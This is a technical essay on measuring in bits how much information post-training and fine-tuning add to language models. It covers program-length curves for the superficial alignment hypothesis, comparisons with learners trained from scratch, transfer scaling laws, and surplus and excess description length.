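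The 1,526 bits are far too few to hold the answers. The GSM8K test has 1,319 questions, so a score of 72.2% means about 950 correct answers. A two-digit answer takes six or seven bits, so 1,526 bits would hold about 230 answers. The rest of the performance must come from the model or from the surrounding software that isn't counted in the 1,526 bits.

Translation gave a similar result. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French score from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. Instruction following required much longer programs. All three models needed slightly more than $10^7$ bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows rules that a computer can check, such as "use only lowercase".

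High scores required long programs in maths too. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about $1.2 \times 10^6$ bits, roughly the size of one ImageNet photograph. The last six points took about 275 times as many bits as everything before them. Much longer programs did not substantially improve on 78.4%.

Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training data at intermediate lengths, and adapters at the longest. This makes some sense, because a prompt can hold only a limited number of examples, while even the smallest adapter takes many bits to encode.

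All these lengths are upper bounds, and the bounds for adapters are probably loose. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens and measured how far training reduced each sequence's code length below its original 704 bits. On a small model with 2.2 million weights, the adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained number. The thinnest adapters on two larger Qwen2.5 models stored 2 to 2.5 bits. Counting 16 bits per number therefore gives a length about five to eight times what the adapter can memorise. Useful adapters could probably be stored in shorter files, though not necessarily shorter by that much without damaging them.

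Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to improve the bounds by combining two kinds of program into one that stored a few batches of training data and a small set of numbers controlling how strongly each batch changed each layer. It did no better than the existing programs. They acknowledge that this may mean the curve is already close to the true minimum, or only that this combination didn't work.

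### Before and after training

The same method can compare a model at different stages of its training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B with random weights, after pre-training, and after post-training.

With random weights, Olmo3-7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K with any of the adaptation programs tested. After pre-training, its best score was 67.6%. On IFEval, its best score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%. The random network's 26.6% probably reflects the test more than the network's ability, since nonsense can easily satisfy a rule such as "do not use commas".

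Tan and colleagues found that adapters on a small random network memorise slightly more than adapters on a pre-trained one, if training can also adjust the scale of the network's outputs. The random network therefore fails because it lacks what pre-training provides, not because the adapter has too little capacity.

But long programs can score higher than 1.1%. The longest programs in the study contain a complete new set of weights. A program of that length could contain the weights of the pre-trained Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned for maths, and score 67.6% while ignoring the random network. The search missed this program because it only trained the random network on data for the task. The result shows how little that data can do without pre-training, but it doesn't measure $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ at large lengths.

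A similar problem affects the most striking number for pre-trained models. On GSM8K, SmolLM3 kept improving until the program reached $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes. SmolLM3's three billion weights take up almost exactly this much space at 16 bits each, so the program presumably contains a whole fine-tuned copy of the model. That copy was made by training on a dataset of only about $3 \times 10^7$ bits. If the training run is exactly repeatable, a program that contained the dataset and repeated the training would produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long. The researchers trained their full copies and their data programs with partly different settings, which may be why this shorter program is missing from the curve.

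Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the same argument against Liu and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the change fine-tuning makes to a model can be compressed to about one bit per weight and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. They reply that one bit per weight is still $3 \times 10^9$ bits for SmolLM3, a hundred times the size of the dataset.

The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed a program of $5 \times 10^6$ bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and one of $2.5 \times 10^7$ bits on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about $10^4$ bits hardly changed its scores. Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes good performance possible and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

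This conclusion calls for caution because, as the paper acknowledges, the post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. A post-trained model may need only a short program because post-training already supplied most of the information that a longer program would have contained. To separate out this effect, the researchers repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but they present those curves in an appendix without discussing them.

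Developers now often add a mid-training stage between pre-training and post-training. SmolLM3's mid-training used 3.2 trillion tokens, compared with 37.5 billion unique tokens in post-training. In most of the paper's experiments, the "pre-trained" model is the model before mid-training. If that is also true here, the comparison attributes whatever the model learned in mid-training to post-training.

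### What the count leaves out

The reference machine in these experiments is a Python interpreter with every Python library installed. Only the script and the files it loads count towards a program's length, not the libraries. One of these libraries is `transformers`, which contains the code for running language models. Even a bare-bones replacement would take some kilobytes, or tens of thousands of bits, so a total of 4,358 bits would be impossible if libraries counted.

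Vergara-Browne and colleagues admit that someone could abuse this rule by publishing a library that contains an entire adaptation program. The script would then need little more than a line to import it, which would take perhaps 200 bits. They say they didn't do this, and that the most specialised library they used is `gptzip`, which compresses text with a language model.

Libraries written in good faith can also cause problems. Suppose a published package includes a good English-to-French translation system. Translation is then a simple task on this machine even without a language model, because a program only has to call the package. The hypothesis is about complex tasks, so translation would no longer support it, even though neither the language model nor French would have changed.

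A total of a few thousand bits means very little as an absolute amount, because it depends on which code is in the libraries. Moving the generic part of the script into a library could cut the total by thousands of bits, while writing out the library code could multiply it many times. Comparisons are more reliable. The 1,406-bit difference between the adapted and unadapted programs for Olmo3-32B doesn't depend on how much code `transformers` contains, because both programs use it. The argument that the program can't contain the test answers also still holds, as long as nobody wrote the libraries with those answers in mind.

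The length of a program such as an adapter also excludes the work of finding it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used all 395,000 MetaMath examples to train adapters for maths. They had no training set for instruction following, so they had another model, Olmo3-32B Thinking, write ten answers to each of 15,000 prompts. After keeping only the correct answers and removing duplicates, they had 37,000 examples.

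A measure of information can reasonably leave out the search for the file, because any information the search contributes has to fit in the final file. But the search matters to anyone who wants to know how hard an ability is to elicit. If finding a 1,000-bit file takes a large labelled dataset, someone without such a dataset can't easily get the file.

The curve also doesn't account for running time. A program that contains training data has to fine-tune the model before it can answer its first question, which requires expensive hardware if the model is large. A prompt of the same length in bits can be used immediately.

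### Whether adaptation is superficial

Several researchers had already rejected the hypothesis before Vergara-Browne and colleagues redefined it. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. Accuracy kept rising as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a fitted constant (unrelated to the $b$ for program length). If a few examples were enough to bring out what a model knows, accuracy should soon have leveled off.

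They then sorted the mistakes of fine-tuned Llama-3 models by type. After 100 examples, the models had mostly learned the required format, but their reasoning errors kept declining with 1,000 examples and with the full training set. Another comparison shows that style can mislead an evaluator. Llama-3-8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after training on LIMA's 1,000 general examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 maths examples. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained one's 0.24% of the time.

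Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training, made a related objection in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. Lambert agrees that post-training mostly brings out abilities already in the model. He compares it to Formula One, where a team starts the season with a fixed chassis and engine and makes the car much faster by improving everything else. But he thinks "superficial" is the wrong word, because reinforcement learning on a few thousand maths problems can teach a model to write out long chains of reasoning, and its scores then improve on many other tests.

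Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer both objections by pointing to $\delta$. A short program can be enough to adapt a model to 72% even when reaching 80% takes a long one, so a score that keeps rising with more data doesn't contradict a claim about the lower level. Their results for Olmo3-32B show this pattern.

This answers the objection, but only by giving up part of the original hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues had inferred that a rather small set of examples would be enough to tune a model. Under the new definition, that is true for some scores and false for others, and Raghavendra and colleagues were right about the high scores. The disagreement with Lambert is largely about the word "superficial". He uses it for a change that has little effect on what the model can do, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues use it for a change that takes few bits to describe. Morris and colleagues showed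 that a small amount of information can have a large effect by training only 13 numbers.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge as superficial if changing only a language model's last layer can add it. This layer converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token, so changing it can affect the choice of words but not the processing that leads up to it. Chen and colleagues trained only the last layer of Llama-2 base models to imitate the predictions of the corresponding chat models.

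This was enough to remove all the toxic and unsafe answers in their tests. On average, it recovered 78% of the chat models' improvement on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 58% on GSM8K. In one example, the base model with the new last layer set out a problem step by step, as the chat model did, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the chat model correctly got 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of post-training is superficial but that reasoning is not.

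Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same approach on Olmo3-7B and found that changing only the last layer gave programs that were both long and inaccurate. They also see no reason to count information as superficial only if a single linear layer can bring it out. The last layer of the smaller Llama-2 model has about 131 million weights, or about two billion bits at 16 bits each. By length, changing it is a far larger change than the adapter that Morris and colleagues used, which takes 208 bits. But Chen and colleagues would not count that adapter as superficial, because it changes weights throughout the network.

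Neither definition can replace the other. Length alone doesn't show whether a program fixes the format of the answers or improves the reasoning. The error counts by Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that the first few thousand bits mostly fix the format, but nobody has taken a short program from the curve and checked what its bits do. Location alone doesn't show this either, because a change deep inside the network may still do something simple, such as make the answers longer.

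A more recent experiment suggests that location is an even less reliable guide. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared what six open models represent internally with what they answer. He trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal state, to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The probes did this well, but the models' own answers were poor, and post-training made them worse on average. Probes were also accurate at detecting whether negated statements were true, but on this task post-training corrected the answers of several models that had been wrong before.

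Laubrock finds these results largely consistent with the hypothesis with regard to the representation of the text. But in two models, he traced the change in the authorship answers to the early layers, so the changes weren't confined to the end of the network. The developers had released versions of both models from each stage of training, and he found this by combining the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of another.

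A probe is itself a short program that reads the model. If the internal state has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe needs about as many weights, or some 65,000 bits. The truth of negated statements therefore has a low conditional complexity even for a model that answers such questions badly. $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ measures how cheaply someone can get a good answer out of the weights, and a model can score well on this measure while giving the wrong answer whenever a user asks. (The authorship task is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because classifiers that only counted words and short phrases also did well. A task that is easy without a language model isn't complex.)

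*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes another dividing line, based on whether training makes behaviours the model can already reach more likely or adds new ones to the set it can reach. Task complexity has no such line, because every behaviour is reachable with a long enough program and behaviours differ only in how long that program must be. A reader who wants to separate elicitation from teaching still has to decide where on the curve one ends and the other begins.

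### Larger models

The largest model on these curves has 32 billion weights, far fewer than the strongest models of 2026. Two studies provide some evidence of how the results change as models grow. Morris and colleagues found that the adapter needed to reach 95% of the performance of full fine-tuning shrank steadily as Qwen2.5 models grew. They suggest that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful of trained numbers for many tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues, who tested models with up to 70 billion weights, found that larger models also gain more from additional examples.

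How many trained numbers a model needs depends on its family as well as its size. With 13 trained numbers, Qwen3-8B reached 94.7% on GSM8K, while a Llama model needed about 500 to reach 85%. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen models generally need about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models for the same performance. One possible reason is that Qwen had seen similar problems in pre-training. If so, a short program would partly reflect familiarity with the test, and a trend across model sizes could reflect how much test-like material each model had seen.

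When a developer keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can't build most of these programs. They can write prompts and count the tokens, but they can't train an adapter of their own design or use the model's full set of predictions to compress a prompt, so only the developer can measure the rest of the curve.

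## Comparison with a learner trained from scratch

A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo3-32B's score on school maths to 72.2%. Working out how much the model contributed to that score also requires knowing the length of the shortest program that would reach 72.2% without the model. In the notation of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the model's contribution is $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, and nobody has measured the first term.

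### The cost of a task without the model

Instead of searching for the shortest program that works without the model, Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that its length lies between two other values:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le C(T_\delta) \le C(T_\delta \mid \theta) + K(\theta) + O(1).$$

The left inequality holds because a program doesn't have to use the model, and the right one holds because a program can include a compressed copy of the weights.

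The left side gives no usable number, since searches find only upper bounds on $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The right side gives a number, but it is a poor estimate of $C(T_\delta)$. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that ordinary zip compression shrinks their models by about a fifth, which leaves about $4 \times 10^{10}$ bits for SmolLM3. If we used the upper bound as our estimate, the model's contribution would equal $K(\theta)$ on every task, so SmolLM3 would get the same forty billion bits of credit for translation as for noughts and crosses.

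Better compression lowers the bound. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network by the choices made in training it. A "student" network generates candidate training texts from its own predictions, and a "teacher" network picks one for the student to learn from. A receiver with the same starting network, training rule and random seed can generate the same candidates, so the message only has to specify the teacher's picks. This takes few bits when teacher and student nearly agree. For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the whole message is about one bit per weight.

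That rate may not hold for a model like SmolLM3, which was trained on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because the message keeps getting longer as training continues. The method also describes the student exactly but the original model only approximately. Even an exact $K(\theta)$ would be a loose upper bound on the number of bits needed to describe school maths, since the weights also contain French, history and much else.

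Researchers have therefore used a stand-in for $C(T_\delta)$, which is what a learner without the model's training needs in order to learn the task. Later work has followed two papers from 2021, one of which measured this in bits and the other in training data.

### Bits saved by a capability

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, wanted to find out which abilities help with a given dataset. They treat a capability as a function $f$ that adds something to the input. For the question "Are there more cubes than spheres?", $f$ might supply the number of each. If $x$ stands for the inputs, $y$ for the labels and $\mathcal{L}$ for the length of the shortest program that produces the labels, then $f$ is helpful exactly when

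$$\mathcal{L}(y \mid x, f) < \mathcal{L}(y \mid x).$$

They estimate both lengths by prequential coding. Retraining the learner after every label would take too much compute, so they divide the data into nine blocks and retrain only between blocks. They code the 64 labels in the first block as if every answer were equally likely. They repeat the procedure with five random seeds and average the results.

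One experiment measured the value of word order on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Encoding the labels took 75% of the bits needed when only the label frequencies are known if the words were shuffled, compared with 50% if they were in order. If the three labels are equally common, word order saves about 4,000 bits over 10,000 examples.

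Another experiment used questions from HotpotQA, such as "Are Coldplay and Pierre Bouvier from the same country?", which are meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. Here $f$ marked the paragraphs that answered simpler subquestions. Perez and colleagues tested two networks with the same architecture, one starting from random weights and the other pre-trained on text. The marks shortened the code for both networks, but less for the pre-trained one. The value of a capability therefore depends on what the learner can already do. Subtracting one network's code length from the other's would have measured pre-training's contribution in bits, but the researchers used the two networks only to test whether subquestions help.

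They acknowledge that the learner affects the absolute code lengths, and they compare only lengths from the same learning algorithm. To depend less on any single learner, they used ten in the MNLI experiment and coded each block with whichever gave the shortest code. Specifying the learner for each of the eight later blocks adds only about 27 bits in total. But seven of the ten were pre-trained language models, and an eighth used pre-trained word vectors. The 4,000 bits therefore measure how much word order helps a set of learners, most of which had already been trained on a lot of English.

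Later work uses the same coding method to measure different quantities. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) also codes labels block by block with networks that start from random weights, but it estimates the length of the trained network as the area between the learning curve and its final level. Qiu and colleagues warn that this subtraction doesn't produce a decodable message, so the result isn't a true upper bound. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* starts from the pre-trained model and has no from-scratch term.

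### Data saved by pre-training

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured the benefit of pre-training in characters of text. They trained Transformers of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from random weights, some had first trained on 24 billion characters of English, and others had first trained on an equal mix of English and code in other programming languages. For each pre-trained network, they found how much Python a network of the same size would need to predict Python equally well from scratch. The effective data transferred, $D_T$, is that amount minus the amount of Python the pre-trained network was trained on.

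When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta},$$

where $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of weights, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and word positions.

| Pre-training data | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half English, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

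In the main example, a network with 40 million weights was pre-trained on English and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. Pre-training helped as much as adding about 1,000 times the Python in the fine-tuning set. The fitted formula gives about 475 times, so single predictions can be off by a factor of two. Because $\alpha$ is well below 1, the multiplier $D_T / D_F$ falls as the fine-tuning set grows.

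Hernandez and colleagues conclude that most of the effect was real transfer from English, not the result of Python hidden in the English text. To test this, they added Python equal to 0.3% of the text, about the amount that would explain their larger networks' performance before fine-tuning. If hidden Python had been the whole explanation, the addition should have doubled the effective data, but the effective data rose 4.5-fold.

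Pre-training hurt networks with a million weights when Python was plentiful. Given more than about 100 million characters of it, they did better trained from scratch, so $D_T$ was negative. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity doesn't allow a comparable loss, because a program can ignore a model that doesn't help, whereas fine-tuning has to start from the model's weights even when they are unhelpful.

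Most later studies predict performance directly instead of converting it into data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) prefers a formula for the loss, the average prediction error, after $p - 1$ tokens of pre-training and $f$ fine-tuning examples:

$$L = (G + A\,p^{-\alpha})\,f^{-\beta} + E,$$

with $G$, $A$, $E$ and the exponents fitted to the data. Setting this loss equal to the loss without pre-training shows that pre-training multiplies the fine-tuning data by

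$$\left(\frac{G + A}{G + A\,p^{-\alpha}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This multiplier is the same for every $f$, but the one in Hernandez and colleagues' formula shrinks as the fine-tuning set grows, so the two formulas can't both be right over a wide range. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) also predicts error directly and finds that on image tasks the amount of pre-training data matters most, followed by model size and then fine-tuning data.

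The from-scratch network may also be badly trained. Hernandez and colleagues used training settings tuned for natural language, and on their small datasets training ended before the learning rate had finished its initial rise. Better methods can improve such a baseline a great deal. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on only 200 million tokens. They strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to as much as 30 times its usual value, and averaged the predictions of several networks. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best their method could do with unlimited computing power.

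If the from-scratch Python networks had improved as much and the pre-trained ones had stayed the same, $D_T$ would have been about a fifth as large. But the pre-trained ones might have improved too. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on maths text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the default method with 73 billion.

### Two baselines, two rankings

The choice of baseline can change which task a model seems to contribute more to. Suppose a model needs 4,000 bits of extra input for task A, which involves a lot of arithmetic, and 4,000 for task B, which involves none. We compare it with two untrained learners, an ordinary network and one with a built-in arithmetic circuit.

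| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits the model needs | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Bits the blank network needs | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Bits the network with arithmetic needs | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Model's contribution, against the blank network | 396,000 | 96,000 |
| Model's contribution, against the network with arithmetic | 16,000 | 96,000 |

The model contributes about four times as much on A as on B when compared with the blank network, but six times as much on B as on A when compared with the network that already has arithmetic. The ranking reverses because learning arithmetic counts toward the model's contribution only in the first comparison. Only the baseline differs between the comparisons, so the data can't show which ranking is correct.

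The true $C(T_\delta)$ is less sensitive to this choice. Suppose the arithmetic circuit takes 5,000 bits to describe. With that circuit added to the blank network, task A takes at most 25,000 bits, not counting the code that both networks share. The figure of 400,000 bits was therefore a loose upper bound. A comparison with one fixed learner still gives 400,000 because it doesn't include a search for a better learner.

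Perez and colleagues' method of choosing a network from a list comes closer to the minimum. If both networks are on the list, task A takes 20,000 bits plus a few to name the network. But someone still has to decide what goes on the list, and a network with the test answers built in would always have the lowest count unless the count included the bits needed to describe the network itself.

The problem disappears when two models are compared on one task. Let the baseline need $b$ bits, the first model $c_1$ and the second $c_2$. The difference between the models' contributions is

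$$(b - c_1) - (b - c_2) = c_2 - c_1,$$

and $b$ has cancelled. If a second model needs 9,000 bits for task A, the first contributes 5,000 bits more against either network. The ratio does depend on the baseline. The first model's contribution is about 1% larger than the second's against the blank network, and 45% larger against the network with arithmetic.

The choice of baseline can also affect which model ranks higher when someone averages over tasks. Suppose the second model needs 9,000 bits for A but only 1,000 for B. The first model is better in total bits, with 8,000 against 10,000. But a benchmark might divide each figure by the baseline's, so that difficult tasks don't dominate. With the blank network as baseline, the first model needs on average 2.5% of the baseline's bits and the second about 1.6%, so the second looks better. With the other network as baseline, the averages are 12%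 and 23%, so the first looks better.

Effective data transferred doesn't have this cancellation either. Hernandez and colleagues compare each model with a from-scratch network of the same size, so models of different sizes have different baselines. A shared baseline would preserve the order of the models as long as the baseline always improved with more data. The gaps between the models would still depend on how fast the baseline learns, and a model that predicts better than the baseline ever could would have no finite score.

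### What an untrained network already has

Even a learner trained from scratch starts with some information. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), which also uses prequential coding, lists what the sender and receiver share before the first label: the network's architecture, its starting weights, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), the training settings and all the unlabelled inputs. None of this adds to the code length.

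The baseline learner's architecture can matter a great deal. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) trained more than 120 Transformers and ResNets on heart recordings. ResNets apply the same small filters at every point of a recording, so they have a built-in assumption that a pattern means much the same whenever it occurs. On new datasets, error fell faster with network size for ResNets, with a scaling exponent 1.3 to 2.5 times that of Transformers. But very large Transformers trained without labels overtook the ResNets on these datasets. The architecture that gives the stronger baseline may therefore depend on the size of the network.

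Tokenizers also contain information. The from-scratch Python networks used a tokenizer with 50,257 entries, made for an earlier language model. Its makers built it by repeatedly joining two entries that often occur together. Naming two entries takes at most 32 bits, so the whole list could hold up to 1.6 million bits of information about which strings are common. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the tokenizer as part of $\theta$. If their random networks kept the trained models' tokenizers, those networks weren't entirely random.

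The optimiser and its settings also come from experience, since researchers choose a learning rate or weight decay that worked on earlier problems. These choices take only a few bytes to write down, yet Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they can help as much as having several times the training data. The length of a learner's description is therefore a poor guide to how much the learner helps.

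A network without pretraining can solve some puzzles that seem to require it. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) presents CompressARC, a network with 76,000 weights built for a set of coloured-grid puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. CompressARC starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, searching for a short description of the grids. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, while a U-Net, a standard image network, solved 0.75% when trained on the same examples.

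The two systems differ in their training objective as well as their architecture, so the architecture may not explain the whole gap. But Liao and Gu engineered CompressARC's architecture heavily. Rotating a puzzle, reflecting it, swapping its colours or reordering its examples changes the network's output in the corresponding way, so it doesn't have to learn that these changes leave the rule intact. Other parts of the network can shift a pattern by one pixel or extend it in a straight line. Liao and Gu didn't train CompressARC on the benchmark's training puzzles, but they used those puzzles to decide what to build into it.

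## Information absorbed during fine-tuning

Any comparison with a learner trained from scratch depends on the choice of learner. Another line of work doesn't use such a learner and measures only what fine-tuning adds to the trained model. Researchers first measured this in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and later in bits.

### Training only a few parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures how much of the gap between a pre-trained model and its fully fine-tuned version can be closed by training only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. For example, if the pre-trained model scores 20% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, a score of 50% closes half the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the gap, and closing 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. This pattern held across task formats, model sizes and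 model families.

A logistic curve, which is shaped like an S, fits the results. If $P$ is the number of trained parameters and $f$ the share of the gap they close, a logistic curve over the logarithm of $P$ has the form

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{P}{P_{50}}\right)^{s},$$

where $P_{50}$ is the number that closes half the gap and $s$ sets how steep the curve is. (The logarithm matters. A logistic curve in $P$ itself that passed through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 would close 49% of the gap with no training at all.) With those two points, $s$ is about 0.64. A thousand parameters would then close about 81% of the gap, and 100,000 about 99%. The curve bends smoothly, so nothing in its shape marks a place where elicitation stops and teaching starts. Its midpoint could still show how accessible an ability is.

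These numbers are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might need fewer of them. But a random choice takes few bits to describe, because a short random seed can reproduce it. Listing hand-picked parameters in an eight-billion-parameter model would take up to 33 bits for each position, about twice the 16 bits of a typical stored value.

A parameter count can't be converted into bits at a fixed rate. Tan and colleagues' tests of adapters showed that training uses only part of the space that stores each number. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even when the parameters are rounded to 8 bits. *How much can language models memorize?* puts the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Both figures are averages over whole networks, and the parameters of a tiny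 adapter may behave differently. When Morris and colleagues compared very small adapters of equal size in bytes, those with 32-bit parameters outperformed those with twice as many 16-bit parameters. Their tests on GSM8K also showed that the same number of parameters does more in a Qwen model than in a Llama model.

A training run can also supply far more information than the file it produces can hold. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) argues that the usual kind of reinforcement learning provides about one bit per attempt, because only the reward at the end carries information about the task. Morris and colleagues made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts per problem on each pass. By this estimate, each run supplied at most about 90,000 bits, while the 13-number adapter holds 208 bits.

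### Surplus description length

In supervised fine-tuning, the information supplied is the total code length of the labels during the first pass through the data, as in prequential coding. This is easy to read from the training log. Thinking Machines points out that this total measures the information needed to memorise the dataset, which is more than the model needs to learn to do well on new data.

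Label noise adds to a dataset's total code length without giving the model anything to learn. Suppose a random tenth of the yes/no labels in a dataset are wrong. Even a perfect predictor then needs 0.469 bits per label, so the noise adds at least 4,690 bits for 10,000 labels. This amount grows without limit as the dataset grows.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, removed this part by counting only the bits above a chosen level. They wanted to know which representation of some data makes a task easiest to learn. If $L_i$ is a classifier's expected loss on new data after $i$ examples and $\varepsilon$ is the loss that counts as good enough, the surplus description length is

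$$\mathrm{SDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max(0,\; L_i - \varepsilon).$$

Once the classifier reaches $\varepsilon$ and stays there, further examples add nothing.

They tested this on handwritten digits, using raw pixels, features from a network trained on photographs, and features from a network trained to compress and reconstruct digits. The total code length was lowest for the digit features with 60 examples but lowest for the photograph features with 31,936, so the best choice depended on the size of the dataset. The surplus avoids this dependence. With $\varepsilon$ at about 0.14 bits, it was about 376 bits for the photograph features and 2,650 for raw pixels. The classifier never reached $\varepsilon$ with the digit features, so the method gave a lower bound of 2,460 bits. With only 60 examples, the method gave lower bounds for all three and did not identify a best one.

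But someone has to choose $\varepsilon$, and there has to be enough data to reach it. Fine-tuning datasets are often too small for that.

### Excess description length

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues replace the chosen level with the loss the model actually ends up with. For a dataset of $n$ labels, the excess description length is

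$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the code length of label $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on new questions. Suppose four labels cost 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final loss is 0.4 bits. The labels cost 4 bits in total, the final model would need 1.6 bits for four new ones, and the EDL is 2.4 bits.

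As in the example with the bird photographs, the sender transmits the four labels in 4 bits, and the receiver ends up with a trained model identical to the sender's. Four new labels would still take 1.6 bits to send. Donoway and colleagues interpret the 2.4-bit difference as information about the task that has moved from the data into the weights.

However, a 2.4-bit file is not enough to rebuild the fine-tuned model, because the receiver needs all 4 bits. Qiu and colleagues' warning about subtracting the final level of a learning curve also applies here.

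Only the first pass counts towards the message, but later passes can still change the EDL. If the model trains on the same four examples again and its final loss drops to 0.3 bits, the EDL rises to 2.8 bits, even though the sender has transmitted nothing more.

A measure of absorbed information shouldn't be negative, and Donoway and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, EDL isn't negative on average. Before the model trains on a randomly drawn example, its expected code length for the label equals its average loss on new data. Write $L_{i-1}$ for that loss after $i-1$ examples. Then

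$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{EDL}] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[L_{i-1} - L_{\text{final}}\right].$$

If no training step makes the model worse on new data on average, no term is negative. The proof also requires the training and test examples to be independent draws from the same source. Very high learning rates can break the first condition, as can continuing to train after the model has begun to memorise its examples.

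Single measurements also contain noise, which matters most when the true value is small. Suppose the code lengths of individual labels vary with a standard deviation of 1 bit. The total for 1,000 labels is then uncertain by about 32 bits. Estimating the final loss from 1,000 test questions and multiplying it by 1,000 introduces a separate uncertainty of about 32 bits, and the two combine to about 45 bits. A measurement of five bits absorbed from this dataset therefore couldn't be distinguished from zero.

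EDL never exceeds the surplus description length measured from the lowest loss the model could reach, because the final loss is at least that high. Donoway and colleagues show that the two agree per example in the limit of infinite data if training approaches the lowest loss. The difference between the totals can still grow. If the final loss exceeds the lowest one by $1/\sqrt{n}$ bits after $n$ examples, the difference after a million examples is 0.001 bits per example, or 1,000 bits in total.

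### Simple cases

Donoway and colleagues use several imaginary learners to show how the measure behaves. In the first example, the labels are coin flips, so each takes 1 bit to encode on the first pass. The final model still needs 1 bit for each new label, even if it has memorised all the training labels. For $n$ training labels, the EDL is therefore $n - n = 0$.

Training on such labels can even make the model's predictions worse. Suppose that after many passes over 1,000 of them, the model gives 90% probability to one answer on every new question and is right half the time. Its test loss is then 1.74 bits, and the EDL is about −737 bits. The value of zero therefore assumes that training stops before the model becomes overconfident.

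In another case, a learner considers eight rules equally likely. On one question, seven of them give "no" and one gives "yes". The correct answer is "yes", which leaves only that one rule. If it gives the correct answer to every later question, the final loss is zero.

In Donoway and colleagues' example, a yes/no label provides more than one bit because the learner gave "yes" a probability of only 1/8. A "yes" therefore provides three bits, exactly what it takes to pick one rule out of eight. A "no" would have provided 0.19 bits and left seven rules, so the average is 0.54 bits, still below one. A label's mutual information with the rule is the average number of bits it reveals about the rule. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so Donoway and colleagues are mistaken when they state that it can be larger than the label's entropy.

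The case still shows why elicitation can require little information. Three bits select a rule that applies to every future question. A pre-trained model may be in a similar position when given "What is 2 + 2?", because "4" and "A simple addition problem" are both reasonable replies. The model can already add, and one example can show which kind of reply the user wants.

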